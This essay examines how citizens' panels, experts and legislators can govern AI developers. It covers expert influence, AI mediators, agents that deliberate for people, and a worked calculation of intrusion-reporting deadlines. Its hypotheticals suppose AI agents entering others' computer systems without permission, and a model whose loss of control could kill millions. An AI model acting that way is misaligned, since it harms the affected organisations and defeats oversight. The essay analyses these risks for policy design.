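Leino, Kulha, Setälä and Ylisalo (2022) tested whether a panel's conclusions depend on the kind of expert it hears and the order in which it hears them. In March 2021 they brought 70 Finns together online for a weekend, in two groups of 35, to discuss Covid-19 restrictions. One group questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday and two health specialists on Sunday. The other group heard the same people in the opposite order. Participants received no lectures or briefing papers. They wrote questions in small groups and ranked them, and each expert had about two minutes to answer without preparation.

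The researchers measured support for five restrictions on a scale from 0 to 50. The average participant began at about 36. By Saturday evening, support had risen 0.66 points more in the group that heard the lawyer and the sociologist. On Sunday it rose 0.31 points more in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the order of the hearings had no lasting effect.

This is reassuring about the order in which experts speak, but less so about leaving some out, because everyone had heard all four experts by Sunday evening. Saturday's results are closer to what happens when a panel hears only one side. After hearing only the health specialists, one group moved towards binding orders instead of recommendations, then moved back after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. This happened on one question out of several, so it may be chance. Groups of 35 are also too small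 to reveal a moderate effect, and 64 per cent of the participants were highly educated, compared with 23 per cent of Finns.

Experts seem to have more influence over what a panel discusses. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analysed more than 380,000 words from Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, including 64 expert presentations and 24 question sessions. A computer model estimated how much of each session dealt with each topic. Topics that experts raised tended to return in the questions that followed, especially when the expert kept to one topic, but members discussed other topics too. Members reacted less to what female experts said. The analysis measures what people discussed, not what they concluded, and questions to a speaker naturally concern her speech. Still, members are unlikely to discuss a subject that no witness mentions.

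The same article cites Muradova and colleagues, who found that the Irish assembly was more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it, though this may be because the experts repeated the better proposals. Climate Policy Journal's *It's not what you say about climate change* (2020) draws on this research to advise people speaking from personal experience to keep to one simple message, while scientists and policymakers can credibly cover many points.

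Repeated testimony is a problem when the experts share a source. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, include "correlation neglect", or treating related sources as if they were independent, among the obstacles to good discussion. Three witnesses who all rely on one developer's figures seem to confirm them independently, but a panel learns little more from all three than from one.

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence recommendations. He doesn't think this is bad in itself. The influence is strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the choice of experts is secretive or narrow. A weekend panel on frontier AI could easily meet all three conditions. Panels with more time, competing experts and neutral facilitators reinterpreted what experts told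 them and reached their own judgment.

### When most specialists have ties to developers

Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Many academics also depend on companies for grants or computing power. If 80 per cent of suitable specialists have such ties and an organiser picks five without checking for them, there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five have ties to industry.

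Outsiders can't always see an expert's ties to a developer. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. This became public only in December, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch later said it should have been more open. One of those mathematicians could have briefed a panel as an independent expert without knowing that OpenAI had funded the project.

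Excluding everyone with ties to developers would exclude most of the people who understand the systems. A legislature needs a way to use their knowledge without depending on their goodwill.

**A panel chosen by a stakeholder board** is the usual method. Involve, a British charity that organises citizens' assemblies, describes an advisory group that checks whether the plans and materials are accurate and balanced. Sometimes an expert lead also helps choose the speakers. For AI, the board could include developers, unions, civil liberties groups and agencies that have suffered intrusions. It could require every witness to declare employers, grants, shares and donated computing time, and reserve some places for witnesses with none of these. Roberts (2022) reviewed 23 mini-publics in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* and recommends that organisers openly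 report how they select experts.

Declarations can lead a panel to dismiss an engineer because of her employer, and the panel may then lose the only accurate account of how long an investigation takes. *Reactions to experts* cites interviews in which witnesses from the private sector said people had accused them of being an "industry mouthpiece". These witnesses, in turn, regarded academics as "loose cannons" who answer to nobody. The board's more serious weakness is that it balances opinions. Even if critics hold half the seats, they can't tell the panel what is in the developer's records if they haven't seen them.

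**A permanent technical office.** Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. Senators and representatives from both parties, in equal numbers, supervised it. Its staff wrote about 750 reports with advice from panels of outside experts and interested groups. The reports usually set out options without recommending one.

One of the office's papers dealt with a field in which most specialists depended on an interested party. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter examined President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, a subject the Pentagon and its contractors knew best. Carter, who had access to classified material, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis for national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

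An office like Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) can employ specialists for years, so they don't depend on developers for grants. Its staff can also remember what a company told Congress last time. OTA's supervising board had the legal power to subpoena documents. But OTA's major studies often took more than a year, which is slow for AI. A similar office would also have to recruit people whom developers pay far more, and it would need political protection, since a new majority in Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has done similar work on a smaller scale since.

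One option is an adversarial hearing. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Experts on each side of a dispute would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other. Judges from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would then publish their view of the facts and leave policy to politicians. In 1976 a government task force recommended testing the idea, but no full test followed.

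Kantrowitz's science court handles experts' ties to AI companies better than a balanced panel does. A developer's expert can be openly partisan, because an opponent will question her. The judges could come from aviation safety or hospital security, where few people depend on AI companies. However, the opponent has to know enough to ask the right questions.

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has experts argue against each other but gives the decision to a jury of citizens. She doubts that facts can be cleanly separated from values, because scientists make value judgments when they decide, for instance, how much evidence is enough. Her jurors would hear experts challenge one another's assumptions, which an agreed summary tends to hide. This format suits AI well because so many disputes are about how to interpret an incomplete test. But it also makes the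 outcome depend more on the advocates' skill, and a developer can afford better advocates. Public money for the other side would reduce that advantage.

**Independent evaluators with access to the model** can produce new evidence. To settle the argument about deadlines, they could give a developer's engineers the raw records of ten old incidents and measure how long the engineers take to identify the affected organisation. If it typically takes five hours, a panel wouldn't need to weigh opinions about a three-day deadline.

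Evaluators also have ties to developers. Many have worked for them or may want to, and an evaluator who needs a developer's permission for the next test has a reason to be lenient in this one. A law that guarantees access, as some audit rules do, removes that reason. Career ties are harder to address, though banning evaluators from working for a company for a year or two after evaluating it would help.

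A stakeholder board is probably the weakest of the four options when the facts are hidden, because it only determines who discusses them. A legislature that could fund two should choose a technical office and evaluators with guaranteed access. The office would know which tests to request, and the evaluators could run them. An adversarial hearing would then be useful for disputes about what the results mean.

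### AI mediators

Citizens and legislators can also get help from AI models, which summarise evidence quickly and can keep answering questions. The best-known experiment in using them to run a discussion is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler published in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

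Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software uses those predictions to hold a simulated election. The members rank the winning statements and criticise the one that comes first. The system then produces revised versions for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

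The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a member of each group also wrote a statement as mediator, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards. Some of these results held in a separate online assembly of about 200 people who resembled the British population. The machine gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportionate weight at first, but gave the minority too much weight after the critiques.

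Participants preferred the AI mediator to an amateur human one 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin, though the researchers used a much weaker model than today's. Participants also supplied nearly all the material themselves. Tessler and colleagues mention that AI could also help people find trustworthy information, but an AI mediator can't provide information that a developer hasn't released.

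The designer's choices also affect the result. Suppose five people would give draft A scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and would all give draft B a 6. A rule that maximises the average picks A, with 7.4 against 6, while one that protects the least satisfied person picks B. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the system. Tessler and colleagues see the visible counting rule as an advantage, because people can inspect it and change it. The model that writes the drafts, and so limits which proposals can win, is harder to inspect.

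### Agents that deliberate for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, go further and have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person and then argues for her views in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and one is also at the University of Chicago.

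The researchers first had agents representing invented people hold 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, which should worry anyone who hopes such agents will represent real disagreement. The researchers then gave them a harder task, dividing a budget among four priorities, and measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted. For example, if she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100.

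Across 5,947 of these discussions, people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, co-operate less or demand specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had less than the others. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. If citizens brought their own agents to a public consultation, those who knew these tactics or chose a more influential model would gain an advantage unrelated to their reasons.

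The researchers then asked 746 real people to try three procedures. Most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. Using an agent came second, and giving their views to a single AI model came last. Using an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part personally, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. But the people who took part personally were talking to four AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how using an agent compares with a discussion among citizens.

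Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents for decisions that rely on private information companies and governments can't readily share. An agent could, for example, read a developer's incident records in a secure room and argue on behalf of a citizen who may not see them. This would let secret evidence inform the deliberation, but the citizen would get a conclusion without the grounds for it, which is close to what Lafont calls blind deference. If the developer also supplied the agent, the developer would control both the records and the agent that reads them.

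### When the regulated company supplies the assistant

Suppose a committee receives 10,000 comments on a bill about developers and uses one developer's model to summarise them. The summary could favour that developer even if the company doesn't interfere. The company's submission is probably long and full of figures, and both length and figures increased influence in the experiment with agents. If the committee can't check the summary, it can't rule out deliberate bias either.

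Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that public bodies are badly prepared for AI-enabled deliberation. A few AI laboratories and specialist firms control most of the tools, governments routinely give up their right to audit them, and no recognised standard exists for certifying them. He also warns that summaries lose unusual views. In his example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software puts them in a vague general category.

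Logging is the easiest safeguard. The committee would record and publish the model's version, its instructions, the comments and every summary, so that others could repeat the exercise as long as the supplier kept that version available. Someone would still have to compare the summaries with the comments to find omissions, but they wouldn't need to read every comment. If 2 per cent of comments raise a concern, a clerk who reads 150 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Weinberg would also show participants how the software classified their comments and let them object.

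A committee could also have models from rival companies summarize the same comments, which should expose a summary that favors one supplier. This works less well on matters where developers agree, such as resisting inspection of their internal models, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Treating three matching summaries as three independent readings would therefore give them too much weight, an error known as correlation neglect. The committee could also swap the names of a company and its critic in the comments and see whether the summary changes.

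Public ownership deals with the conflict most directly. Weinberg wants governments to invest in open-source platforms that public bodies control. But the conflict remains if a public platform sends its text to a developer's model. A legislature could avoid that by running a model with published weights on its own computers. The quality would be somewhat lower, but summarising comments probably doesn't require the most capable model. Governments have interests of their own, as the organisers of the Belgian panel showed when they changed the experts, so a publicly owned assistant would need published logs as well.

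### Should language models stay out of formal decisions?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) review projects that use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to summarise opinions, combine them, represent individuals or facilitate discussion. AI companies funded many of these projects, and some critics dismiss them as "democracy-washing". Lazar and Manuali set the motives aside and ask whether the projects serve democratic values. They conclude that LLMs should be kept well away from formal decision-making.

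They object to automating parts of democracy for two main reasons. First, some parts are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they produce, and automating them loses part of that value. If an AI agent argues for a citizen, she doesn't take part in the argument herself, however well the agent does it. Second, people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need a fair and transparent procedure to settle their differences. The losers of an election can ask for a recount, but they have little way to challenge a model's prediction of how they would have voted.

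High accuracy doesn't remove this objection. Lazar and Manuali describe a project in which GPT-4 wrote new statements to represent people's views, and 84 per cent of participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The other 16 per cent would have good reason to object if the statements replaced their votes.

Lazar and Manuali think LLMs are better used in the informal public sphere, outside parliaments and agencies. For example, an LLM could help a journalist read 400 pages of a developer's safety reports. If it made a mistake, a rival newspaper could point it out before legislators wrote it into law.

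Enríquez and colleagues accept this division but think AI can still do much more for public deliberation by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping discussions civil, at little extra cost per person. They say that none of this requires AI to make judgments on people's behalf. That is hard to accept for summaries, because deciding what to leave out is a judgment. When a ministry uses the summary to draft a rule, the model has become part of the formal process, even if nobody intended that.

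A stronger reply is to compare LLMs with the officials who now summarize the comments. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that officials find large consultations extremely laborious to read, and that their summaries are plausibly incomplete and biased too. Banning LLMs from this work might leave most comments unread. A committee could reasonably use a model as a second reader, provided that staff checked a random sample and wrote the final summary themselves. This departs slightly from Lazar and Manuali's rule but is consistent with their reasons for it, since people would still do the arguing and deciding.

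Anthis and colleagues could also reply that participants rated agents as fair, and that agents could join discussions people have no time for. Their own results weaken the first point, because a procedure can seem fair and still reward whoever tells an agent to write at length. The second point supports using agents to suggest ideas, but it is a poor argument for letting them vote. Better models won't settle this part of the dispute, because even if they represent a citizen more accurately, she would still be absent when the others changed their minds.

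## Which parts of a rule should citizens, experts and legislators decide?

Even if people argue and decide for themselves, someone has to settle who decides what. A rule for AI developers involves several kinds of decision, including what the rule is for, how much inconvenience it justifies, and how many days or tests it should require. Citizens can make some of these decisions without seeing a developer's records.

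### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of the book *Deliberative Systems*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the basic aims of their society, legislators negotiate compromises among those aims, and experts and officials work out how to achieve them. By basic aims he means the things people value for their own sake, the limits they place on the state, and the trade-offs they accept among these. For example, citizens would decide whether to warn people quickly even if some warnings turn out to be mistaken, while experts and officials would choose between two kinds of monitoring software.

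Christiano is responding to a problem that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1957. One vote rarely decides an election, so a self-interested voter has little reason to study trade policy. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón argue that voters therefore ignore good social science, citing the popularity of minimum wages. Christiano replies that economists disagree about minimum wages too. He also thinks people learn about their own values and interests in everyday life, so they need less special study to choose aims than to choose means. Citizens are still in control if officials faithfully pursue those aims.

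He admits that this is "a very big if" and describes four mechanisms that can help. Members of a party or campaign group share aims, so they have some reason to trust the experts among them. People with overlapping knowledge can pass an argument from an economist to a policy analyst, then to a legislator or journalist, and then to voters, though some of it gets lost on the way. Rival parties have rival experts who look for each other's mistakes. Experts who make clear errors lose their reputations, and politicians who ignore their voters' aims can lose office. Together, these mechanisms filter out policies that hardly any expert would defend, while leaving politicians a choice among respectable theories.

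Experts are less able to filter out errors when one party holds the evidence. An economist can catch a colleague's mistake because both can look up the employment figures, but outside specialists have no comparable data on a developer's investigations.

### Can anyone separate aims from means?

The blog post *values only voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) summarises Christiano as arguing that voters should vote on values but not on policies. His chapter draws a less sharp line, because citizens also raise problems that experts have missed and judge whether the government is pursuing the aims they chose. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) goes further and says that choosing aims is not enough on its own. Citizens don't have much control if they set aims but have no idea whether anyone is pursuing them. They need reasonable confidence that someone is,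 and this depends on factual knowledge, which richer and better-educated people tend to have more of.

A more basic objection is that choosing a means usually involves choosing among values. Suppose citizens want fewer intrusions by AI agents. A developer could cut its agents off from the internet during training, or let inspectors read its engineers' private messages to find out what the engineers know. An expert could rank these measures by the number of intrusions each would prevent, but many citizens would also care about the engineers' privacy.

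Christiano could answer that privacy is another aim, which citizens should have weighed against the first. But nobody can list every relevant value in advance, and people often discover what they care about only when they see a specific proposal. Experts should therefore explain the trade-offs before citizens choose, and return to the citizens when a proposed means affects a value that nobody had considered.

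### Oregon's health plan

Around 1990 Oregon tried a similar division of labour. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, it would stop paying for some treatments. An 11-member commission ranked treatments by importance, guided by values that residents expressed at community meetings. The legislature could reject the list or decide how far down it the state would pay, but it could not change the order.

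Fung counts 1,003 residents at 46 meetings, while *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions* (Nagel 1992) uses the organisers' figures of 1,048 people at 47 meetings. Participants discussed sample cases in small groups and tried to agree on what mattered most. Their top priorities were prevention and quality of life, and Fung thinks the commission's eventual rankings reflected the residents' values fairly well.

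Fung's main criticism concerns who took part. About 70 per cent of participants worked in health care or mental health care, and only 9.4 per cent had no medical insurance, although the plan was meant for the uninsured. He thinks the organisers could have corrected this by choosing participants at random or recruiting in poorer communities. Nagel would also pay participants for their time and lost earnings.

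The imbalance may have affected the list of values. Nagel suspects that people who worked in mental health and addiction treatment came in large numbers because they wanted the plan to cover their services. "Mental health and chemical dependency" then appeared among the 13 community values, although it is a kind of service and the commission acknowledged that it wasn't really a value. An unrepresentative group can apparently get its preferred means onto a list of aims. The head of the organisation that ran the meetings said that meetings with more poor people had raised much the same values. But this comparison is weak, because Medicaid recipients made up at most 14.3 per cent of participants in any county.

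Residents also named values without choosing trade-offs among them, a problem that better recruitment would not have solved. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the meetings' values "were not quantified or ranked". The ranking that Fung describes came from counting how often groups mentioned each value. The commissioners sorted the values under three headings: value to society, value to the individual, and whether a service was essential to basic care. They then weighted the headings themselves. By law, seven of the 11 commissioners were health professionals.

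These weights could make a large difference. In the commission's illustration, a commissioner gives fertility treatment 10 points for its value to the individual, 2 for its value to society and 1 for being essential. If value to the individual counts twice as much as each of the other headings, the weighted average is 5.75. If it counts half as much, the average is 3.2. Fertility services finished 15th out of 17 categories. Nobody at the community meetings chose between these weightings, though Christiano assigns this kind of choice to citizens.

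The commission's technical method also contained value judgments. In a telephone survey, 1,001 Oregonians scored states of ill health from 0, meaning as bad as death, to 100. The commission used their answers to estimate how much good each treatment did. Its first list ranked treatment for thumb-sucking above that for cystic fibrosis, and the commissioners withdrew the list. For the final list, they ranked the broad categories first and used the survey scores only within each category. They then used their own judgment to move 40 per cent of the 709 items up or down by at least 50 places.

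Survey respondents took off about 37 points for needing a wheelchair or walker, compared with only six in earlier research based on interviews. On the respondents' scale, a treatment that saves a patient's life but leaves her in a wheelchair does far less good than one that restores her to full health. The Oregon Health Services Commission also found that, for several other conditions, people who had experienced the condition rated it as less severe than people who hadn't. Talking with wheelchair users might have changed the respondents' scores, but the telephone survey gave them no chance to do that.

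The federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan in August 1992, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people, according to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992). Oregon revised its method and won approval the following year. Organisers of AI panels can learn from this to ask citizens directly which trade-offs they would make, and to check any technical scale for value judgments before using it.

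### Two proposals for AI

Under one current proposal, a citizens' assembly would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because assemblies work slowly and some details could be dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits the assembly set beforehand.

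This is close to Christiano's division of labour, which also has citizens evaluate results. The assembly would find it easier to set values than to evaluate results, because its members could not judge whether a regulator responded properly to a developer's warning without knowing what the warning contained.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and priorities a developer trains its model to follow. A developer could ignore all three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that require one.

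The council would choose among constitutions written by others. Candidates could come from developers, research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would report on how models trained under each constitution behaved. It could also reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

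This resembles Christiano's account of elections, in which voters choose among packages of aims that parties have put together. The centre's reports would be important because a constitution with admirable aims can still produce a badly behaved model. But developers would probably supply many of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would compile the materials for the council's three-month briefing. Each developer could also pick whichever of the three constitutions suited it best, so the most lenient one might become the standard in practice.

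Frazier's council would have more influence over a developer than an assembly that can only advise, because federal contracts are valuable. However, the council would choose values for models that developers sell to the government, and would not decide what a company must reveal about a model it uses only internally or how soon it must report an accident.

### How soon must a developer report an intrusion?

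Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to give a developer three days or 30 days to report after it discovers that its agent entered someone else's computer system without permission. The numbers in this example are invented.

If developers use all the time they are allowed, the affected organisation hears 27 days earlier under the short limit. The drawback is that engineers have less time to investigate, so they will warn some organisations whose systems the agent never entered. Let D be the cost of one day's delay in a real case, F the cost of one false report, and N the number of extra false reports that the short limit causes for each real case. The short limit is better when

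27 × D > N × F, or N < 27 × D ÷ F

**Citizens set D and F.** A panel could hear from a hospital that learned of an intruder too late, and from a small firm that shut down its systems for an afternoon because of a false alarm. Both can describe what happened without the developer's records. The organisers could then ask the panel how many days of delay in a real case it would accept to spare one organisation a false alarm. If the panel settles on half a day, D is 1 and F is 0.5, and the threshold is 27 ÷ 0.5, or 54 extra false reports per real case.

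**Legislators turn the weights into law.** Being chosen by lottery doesn't give a few dozen people the authority to bind everyone else, and in Christiano's account citizens choose aims mainly by electing representatives. The legislature should therefore vote on the panel's weights, explain any changes, and then adopt the three-day limit as a penalty default, so that a developer gets 30 days only if it proves that N is above 54.

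**Experts measure N.** An independent evaluator could examine the developer's last ten real cases and work out what its engineers knew after three days. Suppose the three-day limit would also have made the engineers send 120 false warnings that they could have ruled out by the thirtieth day. N would then be 12 false warnings for each real case, and the three-day limit would stay.

The panel and the legislature need to know only whether the figure is above or below 54, not that it is 12. The evaluator could read the records in confidence, then publish its method and a one-word answer. The measurement can also be rough. Even if the evaluator had missed three quarters of the false warnings, the true figure would be 48, and the decision would be the same.

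This greatly reduces the information a legislature needs from a company, but someone outside the company still has to see the evidence, because a developer that wants more time has a reason to say "above 54" whatever its records show.

Citizens can also agree on the deadline without agreeing on the weights. If some panel members would accept only a fifth of a day's delay to prevent a false alarm, and others would accept two days, their thresholds range from 135 down to 13.5, so a figure of 12 is below all of them.

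### When the answer changes

Now suppose that the developer proves that N is 20. The better deadline depends on how much the panel dislikes false reports.

| Cost of a false report, in days of delay | Threshold for N | Better deadline if N is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 3 days |
| 0.5 | 54 | 3 days |
| 1 | 27 | 3 days |
| 2 | 13.5 | 30 days |
| 5 | 5.4 | 30 days |

The answer changes when a false report is as bad as 1.35 days of delay (27 ÷ 20). If the panel's answers are close to 1.35, its members should spend more time on the weights, and the evaluator should measure N more carefully. The legislature could also consider a deadline in between, such as ten days.

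The 27-day figure also needs checking. If developers would normally send their reports on the twelfth day under the long limit, the short limit brings the warning forward by only nine days, and the original threshold falls from 54 to 18. Neither limit helps while an intrusion remains undiscovered in records nobody has read, as the Medicare intrusion did.

A developer could try to raise N by sending careless warnings, so the evaluator should count only those that a competent team could not have ruled out within three days. The panel should also define a false report before anyone starts counting, because this seemingly technical definition involves a judgment about what is worth reporting. If an agent tried a password on a hospital's system and failed, for example, an engineer might call the warning false, while the hospital would want to know about the attempt.

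### A review date and a rule for emergencies

The law could require a review after two years, when the regulator would have records of how the rule had worked. If there had been 40 real cases and 600 extra false reports, N would be 15 and the short limit would stay. If there had been 2,800 extra false reports for the same 40 cases, N would be 70 and the legislature should switch to 30 days. Publishing these totals would also give citizens some of the confidence that Christiano thinks they need, because citizens could see whether the rule was doing what they had asked for.

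The panel's weights may also need revising. For example, hospitals might learn to check a warning in ten minutes, so false reports would waste less of their staff's time. The three-day limit should remain in force until the legislature votes to change it, because if it expired automatically, a developer that disliked it could gain by delaying the review.

Three days is too long if an agent is still inside a hospital's network. Suppose the panel gives each day of delay in such a case a weight of 100 instead of 1. Shortening the limit from three days to one then saves two days, with a total weight of 200, which justifies up to 400 extra false reports per real case. The law could therefore require a warning within 24 hours whenever an intrusion is still going on or threatens someone's safety.

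It could also let the regulator order a developer to disconnect its agents from the internet for up to 14 days. There would be no time to convene a panel, so citizens would have to discuss these powers in advance. The regulator would publish its reasons once it was safe, and would need the legislature's approval for any extension. A panel could later examine whether the regulator had stayed within its limits.

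### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that every false report does the same amount of harm. Later ones may do more, because real warnings are harder to spot among many false ones. If the first 20 false reports each do 0.5 units of harm and every later one does 1.5, the threshold for the three-day limit drops from 54 to about 31.

Adding up the harms also hides who suffers them. Delays might mostly harm hospital patients, while false alarms mostly harm small charities with no IT staff. The legislature could fund technical help for the charities or require developers to provide it. Oregon's experience shows that a plan built on the public's answers can treat a minority unfairly, so some legal protections should apply whatever weights a panel chooses.

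The method is least useful for catastrophic risks. Suppose the question is whether a developer may let an unreleased model run its own experiments, when losing control of it could kill millions of people. There are no past cases to count. Some panel members will refuse to put a price on those deaths, and the others may name prices that differ by a factor of 1,000. The acceptable chance of disaster might then lie anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million. If experts' estimates of the actual chance cover the same range, nobody can tell whether the risk is acceptable.

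Citizens could set a limit in such a case instead of a price, since Christiano counts limits among the basic aims. They might decide that no company may run these experiments until outside evaluators have checked certain safeguards, however valuable they expect the research to be. Experts would then advise on which safeguards anyone can test. A strict limit could delay useful medical research, and a loose one might not prevent the disaster. Legislators would have to vote on how strict to make the limit, without a calculation that could settle the question.
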